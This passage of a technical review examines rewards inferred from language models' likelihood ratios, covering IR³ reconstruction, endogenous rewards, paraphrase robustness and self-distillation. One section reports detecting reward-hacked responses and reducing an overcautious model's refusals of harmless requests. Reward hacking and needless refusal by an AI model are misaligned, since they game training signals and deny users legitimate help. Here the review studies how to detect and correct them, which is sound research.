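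Li, Vu and colleagues also point to a high reward on the number 5, the hours of overtime. The question doesn't give this number, and the solution doesn't show the subtraction that produces it. They interpret the high reward as recognition of a valid step. That is possible, but the colour alone can't rule out that the number became easier to predict for some other reason.

A single example can show that the reward can mark an error, but not how often it does. Even if the researchers had picked the problem at random, one success in one attempt would be statistically compatible with a reward that marks only 5% of errors. They also didn't test a change of style, so the example doesn't show whether an error lowers the reward more than removing a habitual opening such as "Sure,". A convincing test would use several hundred solutions, put the errors in random places, and compare each drop in reward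 with the drop from a harmless rewording of the same solution.

Such pictures can also change during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) tracked the size of each token's implicit reward during a DPO run. The overall ranking gradually approached the final one, but the top fifth of tokens earlier in the run overlapped only partly with the final top fifth. Token rewards learned from demonstrations may or may not be equally unstable.

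### Recovering a known reward

A reward recovered from human writing is hard to check. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, avoided this difficulty by starting from a reward they knew. They used an existing reward model to train a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B further by reinforcement learning. Then they tried to reconstruct that reward using only the language model's responses from before and after this training.

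For each prompt, they collected one response from the trained model and four from the original. A separate network with about 98 million parameters gave each response a score $R$, and training taught it to pick out the trained model's response. With responses numbered 0 to 4, the network's estimate of the probability that response $i$ came from the trained model is

$$\frac{e^{R_i}}{\sum_{j=0}^{4} e^{R_j}}$$

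For example, if one response scores 2 and the other four score 0, this probability is about 0.65. Beigi and colleagues prove that the ideal scores equal the log likelihood ratio plus a constant for each prompt. Their method therefore estimates the ratio from samples, without access to either model's probabilities.

They repeated the experiment with five reward models and compared each one with its reconstruction.

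| Known reward | Rank correlation | Agreement on pairs | Overlap in top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 91.4% |
| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 90.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 92.5% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 88.9% |

Only one of the five correlations reaches 0.89, although Beigi and colleagues claim in their introduction that all of them do. The results are still good, since the reconstruction disagrees with the known reward on only about one pair in seven. The correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs of responses to 0.89 with 50,000, then levelled off.

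This is strong evidence that a likelihood ratio can recover a reward when a model has been maximising one. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because theory equates the log ratio with the reward under reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, and demonstrators needn't behave as if they were trained that way. A faithful reconstruction also copies any faults in the original reward. If the known reward favours long answers, a reconstruction that favours them too will correlate with it more strongly.

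One of their comparisons suggests that imitation alone would lose some of the trained model's improvement. The original model averaged a true reward of 2.15, and the trained model averaged 4.55. A copy of the original given supervised fine-tuning on the trained model's responses reached 3.78, about two thirds of the improvement, while a copy trained on the reconstructed reward reached 4.41. A likelihood ratio from the imitating copy would therefore describe a model that had acquired only part of the intended behaviour.

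Beigi and colleagues next used a sparse autoencoder to look for unwanted features in the reconstructed rewards. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The last step of their reward network is a weighted sum, so each feature raises or lowers the score by a definite amount.

The method finds suspicious features using examples of reward hacking, which are responses that score well without being good. It flags a feature if its contribution to the reward on these examples is positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual contribution. For instance, suppose that restating the question normally adds 0.3 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.2, but adds 0.9 on the hacked examples. The method flags this feature because 0.9 is three standard deviations above its usual contribution.

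In a model biased towards long answers, they flagged 22 features, which fell into four groups based on GPT-4o's descriptions: wordy elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padding with lists. In an overcautious model, they flagged 19 features, which covered stock refusals, hedging and phrases about safety.

The flagged features' total contribution also detected hacked responses well. In the model with the length bias, a randomly chosen hacked response had an 88% chance of scoring higher on this measure than a randomly chosen normal one, compared with 79% for a simple rule designed for that bias. In the overcautious model, the figures were 86% and 63%.

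But the researchers, not the likelihood ratio, judged these features unwanted when they chose the hacked examples. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that they need roughly 100 to 500 such examples, and that collecting them requires some idea of what the problem looks like. The method can turn a vague suspicion into a list of specific features, but an artifact that nobody suspects would stay in the reward.

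Given good examples, the method can apparently make fine distinctions. When Beigi and colleagues trained the overcautious model with a penalty on the flagged features, its refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while its refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. The penalty therefore seems to have removed unnecessary refusals without discouraging refusals in general, a distinction that a list of common refusal words can't capture.

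*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) also raises the concern that methods of this kind return a single reward with too much confidence, although many rewards could explain the same behaviour. It instead estimates a probability distribution over rewards and uses the remaining uncertainty to flag prompts on which the inferred reward is unreliable. This could help developers decide where to collect more evidence.

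### Rewards read from a single model

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, go further and take a reward from one language model, with no reference model and no extra training. They call it the endogenous reward. Like *Beyond Imitation*, they treat the model's logits as the function $Q$ from inverse reinforcement learning. With the temperature set to 1, the reward for a complete response is

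$$\hat r(x,y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

where $V(x)$ depends only on the prompt. For ranking responses to the same prompt, this is simply the model's log probability. Nothing cancels what the model learned before fine-tuning, so common phrasing raises the reward whether or not the demonstrators introduced it.

Li, Xu and colleagues prove a bound on how far the reward's pairwise preferences are from the true ones. At temperature 1, the bound is half the number of tokens times the model's largest error in any token's log probability. With 500 tokens and an error of 0.1, the bound is 25, which is uninformative because the distance can never exceed 1. The proof also assumes that the demonstrators' choices follow the entropy-regularised optimum for the true reward, which again excludes any influence of habit.

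Their experiment is more informative because they tested the reward on *RM-Bench*. In its hard comparisons, as described earlier, the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. *Patterning in Practice* explains that the correct answer has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons, and that both answers have the same style in the normal ones. The normal comparisons test whether the reward favors the correct answer when style is equal, and the gap between the easy and hard scores shows how much style affects the reward. Random guessing would score 50%.

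| Reward | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86.9% | 74.4% | 49.4% |
| Probability that the same model answers "Yes" when asked if the response is correct | 70.7% | 65.3% | 57.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| Tulu 2 13B, trained with DPO | 86.9% | 66.7% | 37.7% |

Li, Xu and colleagues emphasise that the endogenous reward has the highest average, 70.2%, just ahead of the Skywork model's 70.1%. That is impressive for a method with no reward training, but the reward does no better than guessing when the wrong answer is more elaborate.

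A rough calculation, which assumes that the differences in score between right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, gives right answers an average advantage of about 0.66 standard deviations. A more elaborate style adds about 0.46 to that advantage when the right answer has it, and subtracts about 0.67 when the wrong answer does. The effects of style and correctness are therefore similar in size, and they cancel almost exactly on the hard comparisons, where the wrong answer is more elaborate.

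Asking the same model whether a response is correct narrows the gap between easy and hard comparisons from 37.5 percentage points to 13. This method does worse when the styles match but better on the hard comparisons. The model evidently has some information about correctness that the probability of the response doesn't reflect.

The direction of the style effect is puzzling. With no reference model to subtract, the formula should usually favour the short answers. That would make the easy comparisons difficult and the hard ones easy, but Li, Xu and colleagues report the opposite. Their implementation may keep some of the value terms that cancel in the theory, which could explain the discrepancy. Until someone resolves this, the scores are evidence about the reward as they computed it, not necessarily about log probability itself.

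They also tested whether instructions can change the reward, using data on what kinds of response people in four fields prefer. With instructions written for academic users, the reward scored the preferred response higher in 77% of academic comparisons, but with instructions for entertainment, it did so in only 30% of the same comparisons. Each set of instructions worked best in its own field. A developer who knows what the demonstrators wanted may therefore be able to tell the model directly, instead of relying on it to infer this from their writing.

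## Paraphrase tests of implicit rewards

A paraphrase changes the wording of a response but keeps its meaning, so a reward that tracks intent should rank two paraphrased responses in the same order as the originals. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* by comparing implicit and explicit reward models. They gave both kinds the same starting models, preference pairs and loss, so only the formula for the reward differed. An explicit reward model replaces the log ratio with a weighted sum of the entries in the response's hidden representation, a vector that the network computes from the whole text.

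The implicit rewards depended more on exact wording and were less accurate on paraphrases. But they did as well or better when the test moved from chat to maths or code. All of these models learned from preference pairs, so the results apply only indirectly to rewards learned from demonstrations.

### Agreement in new words

Their simplest experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The chosen response always agreed and the rejected one always disagreed. The researchers wrote four responses of each kind for training and two paraphrases of each kind for testing.

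| | Examples from training | Example paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Agree (chosen) | "A truthful reply is yes"; "In my view, the answer is sure" | "My response would be certainly" |
| Disagree (rejected) | "My judgement: no"; "Considering the statement, I say never" | "I lean toward nope" |

Four small models were trained on 80 prompts. Accuracy was the share of pairs in which the chosen response got the higher reward. With the original wording, the explicit and implicit rewards both scored 100%, even on 40 new prompts. With the paraphrases, the explicit rewards still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%.

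Guessing would have scored 50%, so the implicit rewards had almost completely reversed the ranking. The opening words may explain much of this. Half of the rejected responses in training began with "My", so training made that opening less likely. Both paraphrases that agree also begin with "My", while both that disagree begin with "I". A large penalty on the opening word could outweigh everything after it, just as "Sure" did in the "Sure, Paris" example. Razin and colleagues didn't test this, but swapping the paraphrases' openings would be an easy check. If the opening is the cause, the rewards still clearly failed to track meaning, but the result doesn't show that implicit rewards generally reverse the ranking of paraphrases.

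### Chat, maths and code

For a more realistic test, the researchers trained six instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs of chat responses from the UltraFeedback dataset. They had GPT-4.1 reword both responses in each test pair with as little overlap as possible, and also translate them into French and Spanish. The researchers judged 39 of 40 sampled paraphrases valid, and another language model flagged only 9 of the full 400.

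In a second experiment, they trained the same six models on 1,000 pairs of maths solutions from RewardMATH. They tested all the rewards on both datasets and on maths and code questions from RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models.

| Test set | Explicit, trained on chat | Implicit, trained on chat | Explicit, trained on maths | Implicit, trained on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% | 48.7% | 47.5% |
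| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5% | 61.6% | 48.4% | 47.5% |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% | 48.5% | 46.2% |
| RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardBench maths | 51.3% | 73.7% | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% | 60.4% | 74.0% |

Among the rewards trained on chat, the explicit ones were about 11 percentage points more accurate than the implicit ones on both the original responses and the paraphrases. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds by between 6 and 7 points. Translation lowered the accuracy of the explicit rewards by 9 to 11 points and that of the implicit ones by only about 3. The implicit rewards were less accurate in every version, but rewording didn't lower their accuracy more than it lowered that of the explicit rewards.

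Razin and colleagues argue that the gap on the original test set has the same cause, because its responses already differ in wording from those in training. That's plausible, since both kinds of reward ranked over 99% of the training pairs correctly. Paraphrasing also cut the implicit rewards' advantage over guessing by nearly half, from 14.6 points to 7.9, while it cut the explicit rewards' advantage by about a quarter.

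After training on RewardMATH, both explicit and implicit rewards scored about 97% on new pairs from that dataset, but on RewardBench's maths questions the explicit rewards scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%. Implicit rewards trained on chat had scored 73.7% on those questions. This suggests that the implicit rewards trained on RewardMATH learned cues that separate right from wrong solutions only in that dataset.

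Implicit rewards did better than explicit rewards in several tests on subjects they had not been trained on. After training on chat, they averaged 72.0% on the three maths and code sets, against 62.1% for explicit rewards. After training on maths, they were well ahead on code but slightly behind on all four versions of the chat data, where neither kind did better than guessing. Their advantage therefore comes mainly from code and one set of maths questions. Razin and colleagues do not settle why. Each test set has only 200 pairs, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

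Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) had already found, in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, that implicit rewards generalise less well than explicit ones. They trained three models on each of three preference datasets. On new examples from the training dataset, the two kinds of reward did about equally well, with the explicit one ahead in 52% of experiments. On data from other sources, the explicit one was ahead in over 90%. Across five settings with changed data, the implicit rewards' accuracy dropped by 3% on average and by 7% at most. The other sources were mostly chat and summaries, which may be why they found no advantage for implicit rewards. They also found a gap when only the prompts changed and when only the responses came from a different model.

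Explicit rewards are sensitive to wording too. *Reward Auditor* measured how much confidence 26 reward models lost in the preferred response when the wording changed. On chat prompts from *RM-Bench*, replacing key words with synonyms caused a statistically significant loss in 20 of them, and translation in 22. Most of these were explicit reward models. Tulu 2 13B, an implicit reward model trained with DPO, had no significant loss in either case. It may have had little confidence to lose, since its accuracy on *RM-Bench* was fairly low even without differences in style.

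Research on detecting machine-written text gives some indirect support for the gap. *ReMoDetect* (2024) tested how well different scores distinguish GPT-4's writing from human writing. Paraphrasing reduced the performance of four scores based on a model's probabilities by 18% to 35%, but reduced an explicit reward model's performance by only 10%. Recognising an author is a different task from ranking answers, but the result fits the idea that probabilities depend more on exact wording than explicit rewards do.

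### Why the update depends on the words

To explain the gap, Razin and colleagues calculated how training on one preference pair changes the reward of a different response. They assumed that hidden representations stay fixed, so training changes only the last layer, which turns a representation into a reward or token probabilities.

Let $h(x,y)$ be the hidden representation of a prompt and response. Write $y_c$ and $y_r$ for the chosen and rejected responses in training, and $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the new prompt and response. For an explicit reward, one step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the new response's reward by

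$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\, \langle h(\bar x,\bar y),\; h(x,y_c) - h(x,y_r)\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors point in similar directions. The factor $g$ is positive and shrinks as the reward learns to separate the pair. A new response's reward rises if its representation is closer to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's. Only the representations matter, and they capture a good deal of meaning, so a paraphrase can gain reward even if it shares no words with the chosen response.

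The change in an implicit reward also depends on the tokens themselves. Let $\bar h_k$ be the representation of the text just before token $k$ of the new response, and $h_l(y)$ the representation just before token $l$ of a training response $y$. For small steps,

$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) \approx \eta\, g\, \beta^2 \Bigl[\sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y_c)\,\langle \bar h_k, h_l(y_c)\rangle - \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y_r)\,\langle \bar h_k, h_l(y_r)\rangle\Bigr]$$

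The coefficient $\rho$ compares two tokens. Write $\bar p_k$ and $p_l$ for the model's next-token probabilities at the two positions. Then

$$\rho_{k,l}(y) = \mathbb{1}[\bar y_k = y_l] - p_l(\bar y_k) - \bar p_k(y_l) + \sum_v \bar p_k(v)\, p_l(v)$$

The first term is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The next two are the probabilities of each token in the other's position, and the last measures how much the two sets of probabilities overlap.

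Suppose a model answers a question in one word, with probability 0.40 for "yes", 0.30 for "certainly", 0.10 for "no" and 0.02 for "nope", and spreads the rest thinly over many other words. Both tokens answer the same prompt, so the overlap is the sum of the squared probabilities, about 0.26. If the chosen response is "yes", the coefficient for "yes" is $1 - 0.40 - 0.40 + 0.26 = 0.46$, and the coefficient for "certainly" is $0 - 0.30 - 0.40 + 0.26 = -0.44$. Raising the reward of "yes" therefore lowers that of "certainly", although they mean the same thing. The two words are candidates for the same position, so the drop is largest when both are likely.

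In practice, training also changes the hidden representations. Razin and colleagues trained all the parameters in their experiments, and the results still broadly matched this analysis.

### Words that never appear in training

They also prove a theorem about tokens that did not appear in the training responses. It assumes fixed representations, single-token responses and training data that both kinds of reward can fit perfectly. Under these assumptions, an implicit reward has exactly 50% accuracy on any pair of unseen tokens, however long training lasts. An explicit reward can rank such pairs correctly if the representations separate good responses from bad ones in a consistent direction.

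A language model's last layer has a separate row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. When training raises the probability of "yes" relative to "no", only those two rows change. The log ratios of "certainly" and "nope" then change by the same amount, so both words get the same implicit reward.

These assumptions are narrow. A paraphrase of a long answer reuses many common words, and updating the whole network can change the probability of a word that never appeared in training. Within the simplified setting, the difficulty comes from new words rather than new prompts. Razin and colleagues cite a proof by Im and Li that, under similar conditions, implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts if the responses stay the same.

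### Other explanations for the gap

Some researchers had suggested that implicit rewards do worse because their task is harder. A language model used as an implicit reward must make good responses more probable, whereas an explicit reward model only has to recognise them, which is often easier.

Razin and colleagues prove that a model's implicit reward can separate correct answers from incorrect ones even if the model rarely generates correct answers, because the reward depends on the ratio of the trained model's probability for a response to the starting model's. To score every correct response at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one, the total probability of correct responses need not rise by more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With their usual $\beta$ of 0.01, a margin of 0.05 requires a factor of at most about 148. If the starting model gave correct answers with a probability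 of one in a trillion, the trained model could still give them less than once in six billion attempts.

The researchers tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but can be very hard to find. Each prompt described a network of ten points. Both responses listed the points in some order, but only the chosen response formed a valid route. After training on 1,000 pairs, the implicit reward scored 99.3% on new networks and the explicit one scored 98.0%. When asked for a route, the implicit reward's own language model failed to produce a valid one for any of the training or test networks.

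Every response in the experiment contained the same ten numbers in the same format, so vocabulary and length could not indicate the right answer. The implicit reward had to use the relation between the order and the network, which shows that it can learn substance when style gives no clue. The task may have been fairly easy, though. On average, a network lacked about 28 of the 45 possible connections, so a random order would use about six missing connections, and a reward could reject it after detecting only a few.

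Razin and colleagues ruled out two more explanations using Llama 3.1 8B. The gap remained when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward, and when they based the explicit reward on every token's representation instead of the last one's. They also trained a reward equal to the probability that a model answers "Yes" when asked about a response's quality, like the one Li, Xu and colleagues tested on *RM-Bench*. With chat training, this reward scored 71.4% on the original test pairs and 66.7% on the paraphrases, well above the implicit reward on both.

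*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes another way that implicit rewards can reverse a preference, one that doesn't depend on particular words. In its example, a model has three possible responses but only one adjustable parameter, so raising the reward of the first response lowers that of the second. Suppose the second response is the best and the third is the worst. If most training pairs compare the first with the third, fitting them raises the reward of the first and lowers that of the second. Large language models are much more flexible, but the example shows that a reversed ranking can depend on which pairs the dataset includes.

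### What carries over to demonstrations

Razin and colleagues don't analyse SFT, but the same derivation works if we replace the loss for a preference pair with the SFT loss for one demonstrated response $y$:

$$\Delta \log \pi(\bar y \mid \bar x) \approx \eta \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y)\, \langle \bar h_k, h_l(y)\rangle$$

The reference model doesn't change during training, so this is also the change in the likelihood-ratio reward with $\beta = 1$. The coefficient $\rho$ is the same as before, so the reward still depends on exact words. But the formula has no rejected response, so it affects unseen words differently. The table continues the example with four one-word answers and leaves out the scale factors.

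| Answer | Starting probability | Change after demonstrating "yes" | Change after preferring "yes" to "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| certainly | 0.30 | −0.44 | −0.30 |
| no | 0.10 | −0.24 | −1.30 |
| nope | 0.02 | −0.16 | −0.30 |

With the preference pair, "certainly" and "nope" change equally, as the theorem predicts. With the demonstration alone, "certainly" loses the most, and the reward ranks it below both "no" and "nope". SFT takes more from words that were more likely to begin with, and a good synonym is usually more likely than a wrong answer. In this simplified setting, the reward ranks undemonstrated words in the reverse order of their starting probabilities. If the learning rate is small, this order lasts throughout training, because the probabilities of "certainly" and "nope" move closer together but never cross.

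The earlier problem, that inverse reinforcement learning treats answers nobody wrote as answers they rejected, also occurs with individual tokens. A fairly clear remedy is to use demonstrations with varied wording. If some demonstrators write "certainly", its coefficient is positive in those examples, so the reward should depend less on particular words.

The reversed ranking in the agreement experiment may not carry over to SFT. Its main cause may have been that training lowered the probability of the opening "My" in rejected responses, and SFT has no rejected responses. DPO can also lower the probability of good responses more generally. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that builds on Ren and Sutherland's *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024), making an already unlikely response even less likely moves probability towards the model's most likely tokens.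 Almost everything else then becomes less likely, including the preferred response, which is a side effect SFT doesn't have.

Training the representations could also raise the probability of paraphrases. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a general formula for the effect of one training example, which has a matrix in place of the inner product in the formula above. The matrix reduces to that inner product if the representations are fixed. When the whole network trains, the matrix can link different words, so training on "yes" might also raise the probability of "certainly".

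The thesis tracked the probabilities of several kinds of response during SFT. Rephrased versions of a demonstrated answer first became more likely, then less likely. The thesis attributes the rise to their similarity to the demonstrated answer and the later fall to competition for probability. Ungrammatical responses, which are less similar to the demonstrated answer, became steadily less likely.

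Throughout training, the demonstrators' answers to other questions became more likely as responses to a question they didn't address. This is a bad sign for a reward, because late in training a correct answer in new words was becoming less likely while an irrelevant answer in the demonstrators' words was becoming more likely. But the thesis tracked average probabilities and didn't compare right and wrong paraphrases, so it doesn't show how often the reward would rank a wrong paraphrase above a right one.

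The choice of reference model could make this worse. With Li and colleagues' halfway checkpoint as the reference, the reward measures only what changed in the second half of SFT. If the likelihood of rephrased answers peaks before that checkpoint, their log ratios will be negative even if SFT as a whole made those answers more likely. The irrelevant answers, whose likelihood is still rising, would have positive log ratios. With the base model as the reference, the early rise would increase the reward for rephrased answers.

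### A paraphrase test for demonstrations

No published test appears to check whether a reward learned only from demonstrations ranks paraphrased responses correctly. A simple test would be to fine-tune a model on only the chosen responses in UltraFeedback, then use its likelihood ratio to rank the test pairs and paraphrases from Razin and colleagues. This would directly show how much of the gap carries over to rewards learned this way.

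That test would still leave out an important comparison, between a right answer in unfamiliar words and a wrong answer in familiar ones. Razin and colleagues reworded both responses in each pair, so they never made this comparison. A fuller test would use four responses to each prompt: a right answer and a wrong one, each in the demonstrators' wording and in a paraphrase. The wrong answer should differ from the right one by one substantive error, and a person should check that the paraphrases keep the original meaning.

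| Right answer | Wrong answer | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators' wording | Demonstrators' wording | The reward misses the error even in familiar words |
| Paraphrase | Paraphrase | The reward detects the error only in familiar words |
| Paraphrase | Demonstrators' wording | The reward gives wording more weight than correctness |

The first row is a control for the other two. The standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 3.5 percentage points with 200 prompts and about 1.6 with 1,000. The larger sample is enough to detect fairly modest differences.

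The researchers should repeat the test at several points during SFT, once with the base model as the reference and once with a halfway checkpoint. If the pattern in the thesis holds, accuracy on the last comparison should fall as training continues, and fall sooner with the halfway checkpoint. They should also compare demonstrations from one writer with the same number from many writers. If the analysis of $\rho$ is right, the varied demonstrations should produce a reward that depends less on wording, even if the answers are no better.

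## Rewards from showing the model a demonstration

A developer can also shift a model's probabilities without fine-tuning it, by putting the demonstration in its prompt. The same model then supplies both halves of the ratio. If $c$ is the demonstration, the reward for a response $y$ to a question $x$ is

$$r(x,y,c) = \log \pi(y \mid x, c) - \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

A response scores well if the demonstration makes the model more likely to write it. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) train models on this reward in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, a method they call self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). In their tests, SDFT taught new facts and skills better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). But later studies of closely related methods found that the reward is largest on words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", and that even an unrelated demonstration shifts the model's probabilities.

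### The in-context assumption

Shenfeld and colleagues use the earlier derivation, in which the reward is a log ratio between the best possible model and the current one. Nobody has the best model, so they assume that the current model is close to it when a demonstration is in the prompt:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \approx \pi(y \mid x, c)$$

They call this the in-context assumption. In their words, it means that the change in behaviour "reflects the expert's true intent".

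Bayes' rule gives another way to see what the reward measures. If the model's probabilities were perfectly consistent with one another, then

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, c)}{\pi(y \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi(c \mid x, y)}{\pi(c \mid x)}$$

The right-hand side is large when the response would help the model predict the demonstration. A response can help by reaching the same answer, or by sharing the demonstration's headings, length or phrasing. The equation holds only roughly for real models, and the SDFT prompt discourages copying by asking for "a response of your own".

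Shenfeld and colleagues tested the assumption on ToolAlpaca, a set of tasks in which a model reads descriptions of software tools and must produce the correct tool call for a user's request. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded on 42% of the tasks without a demonstration and on 100% with the matching demonstration in its prompt. Copying would also have scored 100%, because each demonstration contains the correct call. The researchers therefore read 50 of the model's reasoning traces and found valid reasoning in all of them.

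They also checked whether the demonstration moved the model too far. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats (units of natural logarithm) with the demonstration in the prompt, compared with 1.26 after SFT on the demonstrations. The prompt therefore changes the model less than SFT does, but whether the change is the right size is unclear because the distance to the best model is unknown.

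Both checks cover only what the model writes when it sees the demonstration. A reward must also score responses written without the demonstration, and a model that can write a good answer from a demonstration may still be bad at judging answers it didn't write.

### What SDFT teaches

In SDFT, the copy of the model that sees only the question is the student, and the copy that also sees the demonstration is the teacher. The student writes a response, the teacher assigns probabilities to the possible tokens at each step, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The student's average reward is

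$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y,c)\,] = -\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x,c)\bigr)$$

This is never above zero, and it reaches zero when the student matches the teacher. In the earlier closing-phrase example, the reference model was fixed, and further training made the phrase much more common than it was in the tuned model. Here the student is its own reference, so a phrase that the teacher uses in 20% of its responses should settle at 20% of the student's.

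That is true only if the teacher stays the same. Shenfeld and colleagues got worse results with a frozen teacher, so they set its weights to a running average of the student's. If the demonstration raises the probability of a phrase from 1% to 20%, it multiplies the odds by about 25. Once the student reaches 20%, the same multiplication would take the teacher to about 86%, and the student would follow. The factor may shrink as the phrase becomes common, but a moving teacher can in principle amplify a habit step by step.

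The clearest evidence that the reward conveys substance comes from facts the model could not have known. Shenfeld and colleagues wrote questions and answers based on Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training data ended. The original model got none of the questions right.

| Method | All details correct | Correct on indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
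| SFT on the questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| Original model with the right article in its prompt | 91% | 100% |

An indirect question might ask which countries needed humanitarian aid that year. A change of style could not supply such facts, so they must have come from the teacher's probabilities. The worked answers also helped, since accuracy fell from 89% to 75% when the teacher saw only the article.

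SDFT also avoided an artifact that SFT copied from the training data. The researchers trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, on medical answers without reasoning. SFT shortened its responses from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. SDFT kept the length at 4,180 tokens and raised accuracy to 43.7%. The missing reasoning came from how the dataset was put together, and SDFT's teacher continued to reason because it was still a reasoning model.

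The method depends on how well a model learns from its prompt. On chemistry questions, SDFT scored lower than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four percentage points higher with a 7-billion-parameter model and seven points higher with a 14-billion-parameter model.

### "Based on the text"

SDFT introduces its own artifact because the student also learns phrases that make sense only for the teacher. Shenfeld and colleagues report that trained students sometimes open with "Based on the text..." or "Following the example...", although their prompts contain no text or example.

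To remedy this, they leave the first few tokens of each response out of the training loss. This suppressed the phrases without lowering accuracy, but they call it a heuristic and say a principled solution is still missing. This masking works only on habits that appear in a predictable place, and it would also discard an intended opening, such as the first words of a refusal.

Masking many more tokens would probably make training less effective, because the most obvious artifacts are near the start of the response, where training helps most. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that teacher and student disagree most near the start of a response. When they trained on only 256 positions per response, the first 256 gave the best accuracy and the last 256 the worst.

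### Style tokens and task tokens

Several groups have applied the same idea to maths, using a worked solution as the demonstration, and call it on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). *RLCSD* (Pan, Tao and colleagues, 2026) measured which tokens the solution affects, using a list of rules to sort the vocabulary into task, style and neutral tokens. Task tokens are digits, operators, mathematical commands and words such as "prime" and "factor". Style tokens are punctuation, line breaks, connecting words such as "therefore", hedges such as "wait" and "maybe", and common function words such as "the" and "if". All other tokens are neutral.

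For each response, Pan and colleagues averaged the absolute log ratio separately over style tokens and task tokens. The mean was 0.263 on style tokens and 0.083 on task tokens, with almost no overlap between the two distributions. They call this privilege-induced style drift, because the teacher has information that the student lacks, and attribute it to the teacher's tendency toward shorter and more assertive writing.

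The threefold gap is real, but it makes the reward look worse than it is. The preceding text often determines what a number must be. If the student already gives the right digit a probability of 0.98, even a perfect teacher can add only 0.02 to the digit's log ratio. The decision may have come earlier, at a word like "if" or "wait" that begins a new line of reasoning. *Sparse but Critical*, which swapped tokens between models, found that ordinary-looking words can decide whether a solution succeeds. Averaging absolute values also hides whether the teacher gave each word a higher or lower probability than the student did.

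### Contrasting right and wrong solutions

Pan and colleagues' remedy is to change the reference. They show the teacher a correct solution and, separately, several incorrect ones, using the same prompt and labelling every solution as correct. For each token, the signal is

$$\log \pi(y_t \mid x, c_{\text{right}}, y_{<t}) - \log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi(y_t \mid x, c_{\text{wrong},k}, y_{<t})$$

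with $K = 4$ in their experiments. If any worked solution makes the teacher more assertive, that effect should appear in both terms and largely cancel. The table uses invented probabilities and a single wrong solution.

| Token | No solution | Right solution | Wrong solution | Ordinary log ratio | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therefore | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 1.10 | 0.07 |
| 17 (the right answer) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 1.10 |

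The ordinary ratio rewards "Therefore" almost twice as much as the right answer, and the contrast reverses this. The contrast is a practical version of the theoretical point that style would cancel out if the reference had the same habits but not the same goal.

Responses need to be scored against several wrong solutions, because there are many ways to be wrong. When Pan and colleagues scored incorrect responses against only the least similar wrong solution available, the average signal had the wrong sign for 51% of them. Averaging over several wrong solutions reduced this to under 8%.

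They used the signal to adjust GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards responses with a correct final answer. These are the average scores for Qwen3-4B.

| Training | Maths | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 60.1% |
| GRPO alone | 77.0% | 63.1% |
| GRPO adjusted by the ordinary log ratio | 74.8% | 61.5% |
| GRPO adjusted by the contrast | 78.4% | 68.2% |
| The contrast without the correctness reward | 75.7% | 62.4% |

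The contrast clearly improves on the ordinary ratio, which made GRPO worse. But without the correctness reward, the contrast barely raised the maths score. The method also needs an answer checker to find the wrong solutions, and much of the appeal of learning a reward from demonstrations is that it shouldn't need one.

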